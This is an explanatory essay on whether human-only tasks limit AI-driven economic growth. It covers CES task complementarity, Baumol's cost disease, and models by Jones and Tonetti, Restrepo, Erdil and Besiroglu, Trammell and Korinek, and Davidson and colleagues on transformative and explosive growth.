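# Is the Economy Still Limited by Tasks That Only People Can Do? Task Complementarity and AI-Driven Growth

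## Complementary tasks and what they do to economic growth

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. According to Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and increases almost twentyfold over 150 years. Electric power, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period, but none changed the growth rate for long. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggested that one reason is that new ideas get harder to find, so each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing.

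Artificial intelligence (AI) could break the pattern, since in principle it could do any kind of work, including research. Many growth economists accept that possibility but argue that it hasn't happened yet. They say that producing almost anything takes many kinds of work, that machines can so far do only some of them, and that the work people still do limits total output. An economy limited in this way is in a complementarity regime. Other researchers think growth could take off while people still do part of the work. The two groups mostly use the same terms, and much of their disagreement is about the value of one parameter they share.

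### Tasks and how they combine

A task is a type of work that goes into producing output, such as reviewing a contract or tilling a field. People or machines can do it. A job usually consists of several tasks. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton recommended that hospitals stop training them, yet there are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and the others still need doing.

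To get from tasks to total output, growth theorists mostly use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i \, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to 1. The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, producers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 tasks combine in fixed proportions, and at very high σ they are nearly interchangeable. Economists call tasks gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. At σ = 1 the formula can't be evaluated directly and is replaced by the Cobb-Douglas form, a product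 of the tasks, each raised to the power of its weight.

In a simple example, two tasks have equal weights and each starts at 1, so output also starts at 1. One task then improves while the other stays at 1.

| σ | Output when the improved task reaches 10 | Output when it reaches 100 | Output when it grows without limit | Share of spending on the improved task when it reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
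| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | 76% |

When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to $1/Y = \tfrac12 (1/Y_1) + \tfrac12 (1/Y_2)$. As $Y_1$ grows, the first term approaches zero but the second stays at one half, so $Y$ can never exceed 2, which is the ceiling in the top row. The second task has become a bottleneck, which many economists prefer to call a weak link.

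The ceiling depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. In this example it is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which is about 1.35 when σ is 0.3, 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9. Tasks are gross complements at all three values, so knowing only that σ is below 1 doesn't tell us whether the economy can grow by about a third or 512-fold before it reaches its ceiling. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 as their baseline in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

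The last column of the table shows that when σ is 0.5, the task that became ten times more plentiful falls from half of spending to 9 percent. Its price fell by a larger factor than its quantity rose, so spending shifted to the task that did not improve.

### Machines replace people inside a task

It can sound contradictory that AI is a substitute for human work and that growth is nevertheless limited by complementarity. The two claims concern different levels. In Jones and Tonetti's model people and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task:

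$$Y_i = \psi_{k i} K_i + \psi_{\ell i} L_i$$

$K_i$ is the capital (machines, software) assigned to the task, $L_i$ is the labor, and the two ψ terms are how much of the task a unit of each can do. Since the contributions of capital and labor add up, a firm uses whichever does the task more cheaply. Suppose a lawyer costs $60 an hour and reviews two contracts an hour, so each review costs $30. If software can do an equally good review for $40, the firm gives all the work to the lawyer, but if the software's price falls to $20, the firm gives it all to the software. In these models, automation means this switch from people to machines.

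After the switch, the firm can review a huge number of contracts, but reviewing contracts can't replace negotiating a deal or appearing in court. Those are separate tasks, and σ governs how they combine with contract review. So if an AI system matches a lawyer at contract review, that shows it can substitute for the lawyer within that task, but it doesn't establish the value of σ.

The same distinction explains why σ differs from the more familiar economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. When labor becomes expensive, firms can also replace it with capital by automating more tasks, which σ does not measure. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the capital-labor elasticity as an upper bound on σ.

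### Baumol's cost disease

The idea that slow-improving work can hold back a whole economy long predates the debate about AI. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors. In the "progressive" sector, most clearly manufacturing, output per hour of labor keeps rising. In the other, it hardly rises because customers are paying for the labor itself. His extreme example is a half-hour horn quintet. Performing it takes two and a half hours of labor, and audiences would be unhappy with attempts to use less.

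Wages link the sectors. If factory workers become 2 percent more productive each year and their pay rises to match, the cost of a factory good does not change. Musicians and teachers must get similar raises or they will eventually leave for other work, but their output per hour is flat, so the cost of a concert or a lesson rises by 2 percent a year, indefinitely. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which a stagnant sector's costs rise because productivity is rising elsewhere.

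What happens next depends on whether buyers can do without the expensive thing. Baumol thought that some activities would shrink into luxuries or nearly vanish, as hand-made furniture and the running of stately homes had. Where people insist on keeping the output, as with education, the stagnant sector absorbs more and more of the workforce. He worked out the consequence for an economy that holds the two outputs in a fixed ratio. If productivity in the progressive sector grows at rate $r$ and the labor force is constant, total output grows at

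$$\frac{r}{1 + K e^{rt}}$$

where $t$ is time in years and $K$ is the initial ratio of stagnant-sector to progressive-sector workers. With $r$ at 2 percent and workers evenly split at the outset, growth starts at 1 percent a year, drops to about 0.5 percent after fifty years, and to about 0.2 percent after a hundred. The progressive sector is still improving as fast as ever. It just employs hardly anyone.

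Two later papers supplied the rest of the framework. In 1993 Michael Kremer published his O-ring model of economic development, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. According to the blog Conversable Economist, its lesson is that any complicated process is limited by its most fragile or hardest-to-replace part. In 1998 Joseph Zeira described growth as the gradual transfer of tasks from labor to capital. His model set σ equal to 1 and predicted that the growth rate and capital's share of income should both rise as machines take over more tasks, but neither did over most of the twentieth century. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, kept Zeira's picture of automation but set σ below 1, which brings in Baumol's mechanism and makes growth depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

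### Income shares and productivity

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. Jones and Tonetti calculate that in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023, the labor share averaged 65 percent and the capital share 35 percent.

The shares also serve as weights for calculating how much each input contributes to growth. Suppose that in some year output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labor by 1 percent. Capital contributes 0.35 × 3, or about 1 percentage point of the growth, and labor contributes 0.65 × 1, or 0.65 points. The remaining growth, roughly 1.3 points, is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the usual proxy for technological progress, but it also reflects anything else that changes output without changing measured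 inputs, such as a worse allocation of resources between firms. Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP in US private business has grown by 1.2 percent a year since 1950.

Industrial economies have typically had a steady growth rate and a steady labor share. Economists call these patterns the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who described them in 1957. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue that if AI could replace labor throughout production, growth would rise sharply and the labor share would fall toward zero. They also point out that steady growth is recent. World growth sped up sharply with the Industrial Revolution, so the long-running rate of 2 percent a year need not continue.

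### Transformative growth and explosive growth

Writers on AI use several terms for fast growth, and their meanings differ widely. Transformative growth means output growth sustained at several times the present rate, with 10 percent a year as the working threshold. At that rate, an economy doubles in a little over seven years.

Definitions of transformative AI differ. Trammell and Korinek reserve the term for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, instead defines it by its results, as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If that average is 1.2 percent, TFP would have to grow by at least 3.6 to 6 percent a year. Because higher productivity also leads to more investment,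 output per worker would grow faster in the long run, at about 5.5 to 9 percent a year if the capital share stayed at 35 percent. AI could therefore meet this second definition and still fall a little short of the 10 percent line.

Explosive growth has a loose sense and a strict one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the loose sense: world output in a year exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous level. Measuring against the previous peak keeps a rebound from a disaster from counting. In the strict sense, which belongs to mathematical models, the growth rate keeps rising until output becomes infinite at a finite date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II growth explosion. (In their Type I the growth rate also rises forever, but output is finite at every date.)

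In a simple example of explosive growth in the strict sense, growth starts at 2 percent a year and the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Growth reaches 10 percent after 40 years and 30 percent after about 47, and output becomes infinite in year 50. No real economy will get there, because something the model leaves out would intervene first. But the example shows that an economy on an explosive path can look ordinary for decades. It also shows that steady growth of 10 percent, continued forever, would transform the world without being explosive in the strict sense.

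### Three statements inside one claim

The claim that AI-driven transformative growth is possible later but is not happening now combines three statements:

1. Tasks are gross complements, meaning that σ is below 1.
2. People still do some essential tasks, because machines cannot yet do all of them at lower cost.
3. Growth is not transformative today.

Growth economists who defend the claim argue that growth is slow because tasks are complements and people still do some of the essential ones. Each of these three statements could be true or false independently of the others, and each needs different evidence. The value of σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another in production. Whether people still do essential tasks depends on what machines can do and what they cost. The national accounts report the growth rate.

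Slow growth is weak evidence for complementarity. Even if tasks were gross substitutes, growth could be slow because firms had only begun to install the machines. In that case the elasticity of substitution, σ, would be above 1, and no task would be strictly essential in the CES formula, even though people still did some of the work. Fast growth would not refute complementarity either. With σ at 0.9 and a ceiling on output hundreds of times above its present level, an economy could grow at transformative rates for a long time while people kept doing tasks that would eventually limit it.

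Tasks could also remain complements after human tasks stop limiting growth. In the two-task example, output stalls at 2 because only one task improves. If machines do both tasks and both reach 10, output is 10, whatever the value of σ. Aghion and colleagues find the same in their full model. Once machines can do every task in production, output grows in proportion to capital, and further technical progress raises the growth rate, even though σ is still below 1. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth also explodes when machines take over the last weak links, with σ still at 0.3. Even a solid estimate of σ below 1 is therefore not enough to predict how long human tasks will limit growth, because that depends on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks.

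## Why growth stays limited while people still do essential tasks

Aghion and colleagues wanted a model in which automation could continue while growth and the capital share stayed level, as they mostly did in the twentieth century. In it, machines do a fraction β of all tasks, people do the rest, and σ is below 1. If capital $K$ spreads evenly over the machine tasks and labor $L$ over the human ones, output is

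$$Y = \left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The term $L/(1-\beta)$ is the amount of labor at each human task. Suppose 100 people do 50 tasks, two people to a task. If machines take over 25 of the tasks, the same people can work four to a task. Nobody has become more skilled, but the tasks that were holding output back now get twice as much labor. Capital has to stretch over more tasks, which does little harm as long as machines are plentiful. (Automation raises output in this model only if each machine task has more capital than each human task has labor.)

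Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, output eventually grows at a steady rate of θ/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.5, growth of 2 percent requires machines to take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. In their simulation of such an economy, the capital share rises from zero to about a third and stops there. Workers keep the rest of national income even as the fraction of tasks they do shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are essential and labor is scarce. Since steady automation produces steady growth in this model, AI would raise growth only if it took over the remaining human tasks faster than earlier machines did.

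The result holds only as the automated share approaches 100 percent, and only if machines never get better at the tasks they already do. It also depends on the pace of automation. If machines take over tasks too quickly relative to the rate of investment, the capital share goes to 100 percent and output eventually grows in proportion to capital, even though σ is below 1 and people still do a few tasks.

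Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, showed how growth can be steady long before machines do nearly everything. (This is Benjamin Jones, who also wrote the paper with Aghion; "Jones" alone means Charles Jones.) In their model, a machine can get better at a task it already does or take over a task from people. With σ below 1, better machines lower the capital share because their output becomes cheap, while wider automation raises it. In a simple version, the capital share equals the automated fraction of tasks divided by an index of machine quality. If machines do half the tasks and the index is 1.5, capital earns a third of income. If both rise by a fifth, to 60 percent and 1.8, capital still earns a third. This balance might describe a modern economy, but it can't last forever because the automated fraction can't exceed 1. Once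 that fraction gets close to 1, further improvement in machines pushes the capital share toward zero.

### A hundred million times more computing power

Jones sees the history of computing as the clearest illustration of weak links. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, which is growth of about 45 percent a year over fifty years. Over the same period, income per person grew 2 percent a year, rising by a factor of 2.7. Jones's explanation is that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

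The record of computing is strong evidence against easy substitution, but much weaker evidence that σ is well below 1. Suppose computing tasks earned 1 percent of GDP at the start, and their output then rose 100-million-fold while everything else stayed the same. With σ at 2, the CES formula implies that total output would have risen about 10,000-fold, which didn't happen. With σ at 0.5, it would have risen by 1 percent. With σ at 1, it would have risen by 20 percent, or less than 0.4 percent a year over fifty years, and a contribution that small could easily go unnoticed in an economy growing 2 percent a year.

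Jones's example of the matrix concerns research, where a bottleneck would matter most because new ideas are the usual source of long-run growth. Aghion and colleagues apply the same task model to research. If new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, a single jump in the automated share of research tasks raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. But continuing automation raises that rate, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If σ in research were above 1, researchers would be unnecessary, and accumulating capital would be enough for explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason for treating σ below 1 as the natural case.

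### The gain from doing some tasks infinitely well

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines did a fixed set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Their derivation starts from the CES formula, rearranged:

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

In competitive markets, each task's term on the right, divided by the total, equals that task's share of GDP. Let $s$ be the combined share of the tasks that machines will do infinitely well. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so as the output of those tasks goes to infinity their terms go to zero. The sum shrinks to $1-s$ times its former size. Solving for output gives

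$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table shows new output as a multiple of old output.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Share of GDP, $s$ | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

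Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2 percent richer. The figure for cognitive work comes from a rough calculation by Jones and Tonetti, who assume that half of labor's roughly two-thirds share of GDP pays for work that someone could do remotely at a computer. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 19 percent. The bottom row assumes that machines do 95 percent of tasks and that these tasks account for 95 percent of GDP.

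An advantage of the formula is that statisticians record what buyers spend on software, so $s$ is observable, unlike the fraction of all tasks that a technology covers. But the result depends heavily on σ, as in the two-task example. In the bottom row, it ranges from less than fourfold to 8,000-fold.

The formula also holds the output of every other task fixed, although displaced workers would presumably look for other jobs. If the half of the workforce that does cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19. Retraining that many people would take a long time, so the gain may be closer to 19 percent at first.

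These are one-time gains, so their effect on the growth rate depends on how long they take to arrive. A 19 percent gain spread over ten years adds a little under 2 percentage points a year, which would roughly double American growth, but only for that decade. A 20-fold gain over thirty years is growth of more than 10 percent a year, fast enough to count as transformative. The case for slow growth therefore depends on either a low σ or slow automation.

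### Three long-run cases

The outcome after that depends on the last human tasks, some of which machines may never learn to do. Jones and Tonetti list several that people seem likely to keep for at least a few decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. If 5 percent of tasks stay human forever, output can still rise by roughly the multiples in the bottom row of the table. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The capital share falls to zero even though machines do 95 percent of the tasks, because nearly all spending shifts to the other 5 percent.

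Suppose instead that machines can do everything. As the economy gets richer, wages rise, and eventually machines become cheaper than people at every task. Growth then explodes, because ever better machines produce the output that is invested in more machines, and capital's share of income reaches 100 percent.

In an intermediate case, people always do some tasks, but the fraction they do shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. Theory alone does not determine what happens to growth here, and Jones and Tonetti constructed examples with explosive growth and examples without it. The outcome depends on the strength of a feedback loop in which more output pays for more research, research improves machines, and machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. Growth settles at a steady rate if the loop is weak enough and explodes if it is strong enough. In the version they simulate,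 the capital share settles at a little over a third.

Today's growth rate gives almost no information about which case applies. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of an economy where AI continues past patterns of automation, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

### Work that people could keep without limiting growth

In the CES formula with σ below 1, every task is essential, so any tasks that people keep doing will eventually limit growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a more general production function that does not imply this. Restrepo studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. Computing power in this economy grows without limit.

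Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. It is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics and science. Supplementary work might include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and possibly academic economics. People value these things, but he thinks they would not treat a smaller supply as a crisis.

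His main result is that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If they did only some of it, their part would expand as computing power grew while the human part stayed fixed, and the human part would become valuable enough to be worth spending computing power on too. Supplementary work need never become that valuable, so people may keep doing it. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power, and labor's share of income goes to zero.

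Wages remain positive in this economy because computing power is scarce, but they have a ceiling. If replicating an hour of a therapist's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of output, nobody will pay a therapist more than $30 an hour. The ceiling stops rising once AI has fully developed, even though the economy keeps growing.

So the fact that many people still have jobs would not show that they limit growth. A better indicator is the price of their work, which keeps rising as the rest of the economy expands if that work is a bottleneck. No task in the CES formula is supplementary in Restrepo's sense, though, because at any finite σ, if output grows without limit and the quantity of one task stays fixed, the value of one more unit of that task also grows without limit. Restrepo's examples of hospitality and court judgments are only illustrative, and whether they are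 supplementary in practice is an empirical question.

Restrepo also takes the growth of computing power as given. When AI does research as well, output grows faster than computing power, but it does not explode unless computing power does. The model does not describe an economy that could spend its extra output on building chips ever faster.

### How finely to divide the work

The value of σ depends on how work is divided into tasks. Reviewing a contract could count as one task or as four: reading the contract, spotting unusual clauses, checking them against the law and deciding which ones to dispute. If software does all but the last, it has automated three of the four tasks, but it is unclear whether it has automated contract review as a whole.

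The formula for infinite automation still holds when tasks are split, as long as the pieces combine with the same σ as everything else, because the formula uses shares of GDP rather than the number of tasks. But the pieces may combine with a different σ. For example, a bus ride can easily replace a taxi ride, even though food can't do much to replace housing. Economists therefore can't assume that an estimate of σ for broad categories holds for narrow ones.

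A finer list of tasks also makes it easier to find something that people still do, but those tasks can be a tiny part of the economy. Suppose machines did everything infinitely well except for tasks that now account for 0.1 percent of GDP. Output could still rise 19-fold with σ at 0.3, and 1,000-fold with σ at 0.5, before those tasks prevented further growth.

### Whether the list of tasks is fixed

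Jones and Tonetti assume that the list of tasks is permanent and that progress consists of new ways to do them. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti chose this assumption because, when tasks are complements, each new essential task is one more weak link, so inventing tasks could easily reduce output. They also explored a version in which new products bring new tasks, and it gave many of the same predictions.

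In an earlier model by Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu, which Aghion and colleagues discuss, research creates new tasks for people as well as automating old ones. If the two processes keep pace, the fraction of tasks that are automated stays constant, and the growth rate and the capital share can stay constant too. In that case, new human tasks would prolong the complementarity regime.

Producers can also find ways to do without a task. A recording lets millions of people hear Baumol's horn quintet without any more work from the musicians, and nobody had to build a machine that plays the horn. Jones and Tonetti could treat the recording as a new procedure for an old task, "providing music". That seems reasonable, but it makes it harder to be confident that any task will always need people. Even if no robot can copy a kindergarten teacher, there may be some quite different way to look after and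 teach small children. Parents might reject it, just as some audiences still insist on a live quintet.

### Whether physical work stays a bottleneck

Most of the tasks that look safest from AI are physical. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that can do only cognitive work but improves itself until its intelligence is unbounded. They think it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, so the direct effect on output could be modest, as in the middle row of the table. The indirect effect could be much larger, because the AI might also work out how to do physical tasks better.

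Some physical limits would remain even then. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, whereas power plants have improved only modestly and face limits such as Carnot's theorem, which caps the fraction of heat that any engine can turn into useful work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources. These limits are different from a shortage of people. If machines can build and run power plants, the economy can get more energy by building more of them, even if each one is no more efficient than before. A shortage of land or fuel could eventually stop that expansion, whether or not people still had essential work.

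*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) examines what happens if physical work is much harder to automate than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people do without effort, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard for machines, while things people find hard, such as mathematics, tend to be easier. In Bara's example, replicating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replicating an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by about 22 percent a year, machines can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. In the decades between, labor earns half of all income.

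The dates depend heavily on rough inputs. If computing power doubled every year, the wait for physical automation would shrink from 92 years to 27. But Bara's example has only about half a million full-time workers, and replacing a realistic workforce would take far more computing power. In his model, people keep physical work permanently only if automating it is impossible or computing power stops growing.

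Bara also sets σ between cognitive and physical work at 1, which allows transformative growth even if people do all the physical work forever. In his example, they get no better at it, but output still grows by about 10 percent a year because it grows half as fast as computing power. If σ were 0.5 and each kind of work earned half of GDP, output could only double, however much computing power grew.

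A low σ matters less if capable robots arrive soon. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) responds to Jones and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation sooner than Jones does.

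## How growth could take off before every task is automated

The argument for explosive growth begins with the supply of labor. A country can build more machines by saving more, but it can't add workers that way. As machines accumulate, there are fewer workers per machine and each new machine adds less output, so investment alone can't keep growth high. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this limit, because investors could buy more of it just as they buy more machines.

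### Labor that investors can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu base their case on increasing returns to scale. An economy that doubled all its machines and workers should produce about twice as much, because it could run a second copy of everything it already does. It would also have twice as many researchers, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output should more than double. If the workers were AIs, the extra output would pay for more of them, and they would produce still more.

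The loop is weaker if new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that 10 percent more research effort eventually raises American TFP by about 3.2 percent. On that estimate, growth explodes if 10 percent more machines and AI workers directly add more than 6.8 percent to output, because the two gains then total more than 10 percent. Simple duplication would add the full 10 percent.

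Their second model has no technical progress at all. The economy only builds more machines and more AI workers, and it still grows by over 30 percent a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than

$$\$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where $s$ is the fraction of output that goes into investment. At an investment rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at roughly the same figure for the actual cost by combining the price of computing hardware with a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. That assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it leaves out the cost of robots for physical work. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

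For Trammell and Korinek, the key number is how many machines one machine can build in a year. If a machine can build half a copy of itself each year and owners invest half of all output, the stock of machines grows by 25 percent a year before wear and tear, even without new inventions. If inventions keep raising that number, the growth rate keeps rising too.

They also estimate how much natural resources would slow this down. Resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed at 5 percent after full automation, output would grow 20 times as fast as TFP, so TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year would produce output growth of 24 percent. The calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 between land and everything else. If land is a gross complement, it eventually stops growth, though Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon.

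Most of these results describe an economy in which machines can do nearly all the work. Economists who emphasize weak links also expect fast growth in that case. But Trammell and Korinek describe one exception, in which only the production of machines runs without people. Suppose this makes the capital stock grow by 30 percent a year, while consumer industries still need workers. If the elasticity between capital and labor in those industries is exactly 1 and capital earns a third of their income, consumption grows by 10 percent a year and workers keep two-thirds of that income. With an elasticity below 1, the need for labor would again limit growth. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it relies so heavily on the elasticity being exactly 1.

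### Feedback from partial automation

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how much automation explosive growth requires when people still do some of the work in every sector. The model has four sectors: production of goods and services, research on AI software, research on computing hardware, and general research that raises productivity everywhere else. In each, AI does some fraction of the tasks that people used to do. In the basic version, σ is 1.

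The amount of AI labor depends on how much hardware the economy has bought, how good the hardware is and how efficiently the software uses it. More AI labor can improve all three. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks in every activity, 10 percent more AI labor is equivalent to 2 percent more labor in each. The effects are roughly as follows:

- Production eventually rises by 2 percent, which pays for 2 percent more hardware.
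- Software becomes 2 percent more efficient.
- Hardware becomes 10 percent better, because research on it has historically had much higher returns.
- General research raises output by a further 1.1 percent, which again pays for more hardware.

Together these raise AI labor by about 15 percent, more than the 10 percent that started the process, so the next round is larger and growth explodes. If they had raised it by less than 10 percent, each round would have been smaller than the last, and growth would have settled at a higher but steady rate.

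For other automated shares, the condition for explosive growth is

$$\beta_Y + \beta_S + 5\,\beta_H + 0.53\,\beta_A > 1$$

where the β terms are the automated shares of production, software research, hardware research and general research. The weights on research reflect how quickly ideas get harder to find. For general research, the weight combines two effects. The Bloom estimate of 0.32 gives the effect on TFP, and higher TFP also leads to more investment. Dividing 0.32 by a labor share of 0.6 gives 0.53.

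If the four shares are equal, the threshold is 1 divided by 7.53, or about 13 percent. Growth would respond well before that. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the automated share that would double the long-run growth rate at 8 percent. Growth rises steeply near the threshold because the total gain increases faster and faster as each round gets closer in size to the one before. If each round is half as large as the one before, an initial gain of 1 percent ends up as 2 percent, but if each is nine-tenths as large, it ends up as 10 percent.

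Automating all of software research and nothing else would bring the sum only to 1, the borderline for growth to take off. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI systems completed 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Even if all of that work counted as automated software research, it would add only 0.26 to the sum.

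Once AI does all the software research, a little automation elsewhere makes a large difference. If AI also does 5 percent of the tasks in the other three activities, the sum rises to 1.33. Output then becomes infinite within six years in a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI instead does the same share of tasks in all four activities, output becomes infinite in 16 years at a share of 15 percent and in 9 years at 20 percent. The sum determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on how quickly each loop runs, and the explosion could take many decades if the sum is just above the threshold.

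Hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the total weight, so the 13 percent figure depends on chips continuing to improve as readily as they have in the past. If the weight on hardware research were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would be about 20 percent. That is still a small share, so a moderate error in the weights would not overturn the result, which depends much more on the assumption that σ is 1.

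The research weights also assume, as standard growth models do, that adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) questions this assumption. A robot factory, for example, can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. Historically, research effort grew slowly enough that a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than the time these steps take. That could change if AI multiplied the number of researchers very quickly.

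The outcome then depends on how fast researchers get better at dividing up work and combining the results. If this ability grows as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it grows more slowly than effort but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it grows just fast enough to support steady progress, automating research raises the growth rate once. Trammell thinks an explosion remains likely, but hardly anyone has tried to measure how quickly this ability improves.

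### How fast automation must be when tasks are complements

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that setting σ to 1 rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important to the economics of AI. With σ below 1, AI labor loses value as it becomes more plentiful, and the feedback weakens.

Suppose again that AI does 20 percent of the tasks in every activity, but σ is 0.5 and every task starts with the same amount of labor. At first, 10 percent more AI labor is equivalent to 2 percent more labor overall. Once AI labor has grown tenfold, another 10 percent is equivalent to only 0.24 percent more. The feedback drops below the threshold much earlier, once AI labor has grown by about 60 percent. With a fixed automated share, growth therefore speeds up for a while and then fades, never exploding, because the human tasks become scarce relative to everything else.

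Automating more tasks can offset this by letting people concentrate on the tasks that remain. The table continues the example. AI's weight is the percentage by which total labor input rises when AI labor rises by 1 percent.

| AI labor per person, relative to the start | AI's weight if the automated share stays at 20% | Automated share that keeps AI's weight at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
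| 10 | 0.024 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 89% |

Davidson and colleagues express the requirement as a speed. Let β be the automated share, $M$ the amount of AI labor and $L$ the amount of human labor. AI's weight doesn't decline as long as

$$\text{rate of fall of } \frac{1-\beta}{\beta} \;\ge\; (1-\sigma) \times \text{growth rate of } \frac{M}{L}$$

The ratio of unautomated to automated tasks must fall at least (1 − σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI labor to human labor rises. At σ = 1 the required rate is zero, so growth can explode without any further automation. As σ approaches zero, the task ratio must fall almost as fast as the labor ratio rises. Meeting this condition only maintains the strength of the feedback, which must already be above the threshold for growth to explode.

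If AI labor per person grows by 40 percent a year and σ is 0.5, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks must fall by 20 percent a year (both rates are continuously compounded). An automated share that starts at 81 percent would then have to reach about 84 percent after one year, 92 percent after five and 97 percent after ten.

Past automation was roughly a tenth as fast as in the example. According to Jones and Tonetti, who measured automation with the help of ChatGPT, machines did 72 percent of tasks in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The ratio of unautomated to automated tasks fell from 0.39 to 0.23, or by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, AI labor growth of 40 percent a year would satisfy the condition only if σ were about 0.95. Models of AI-driven growth generally use lower values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 for AI research and cites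 a range of 0.5 to 0.67 in earlier models. With σ at 0.61, the ratio would have to fall by about 16 percent a year.

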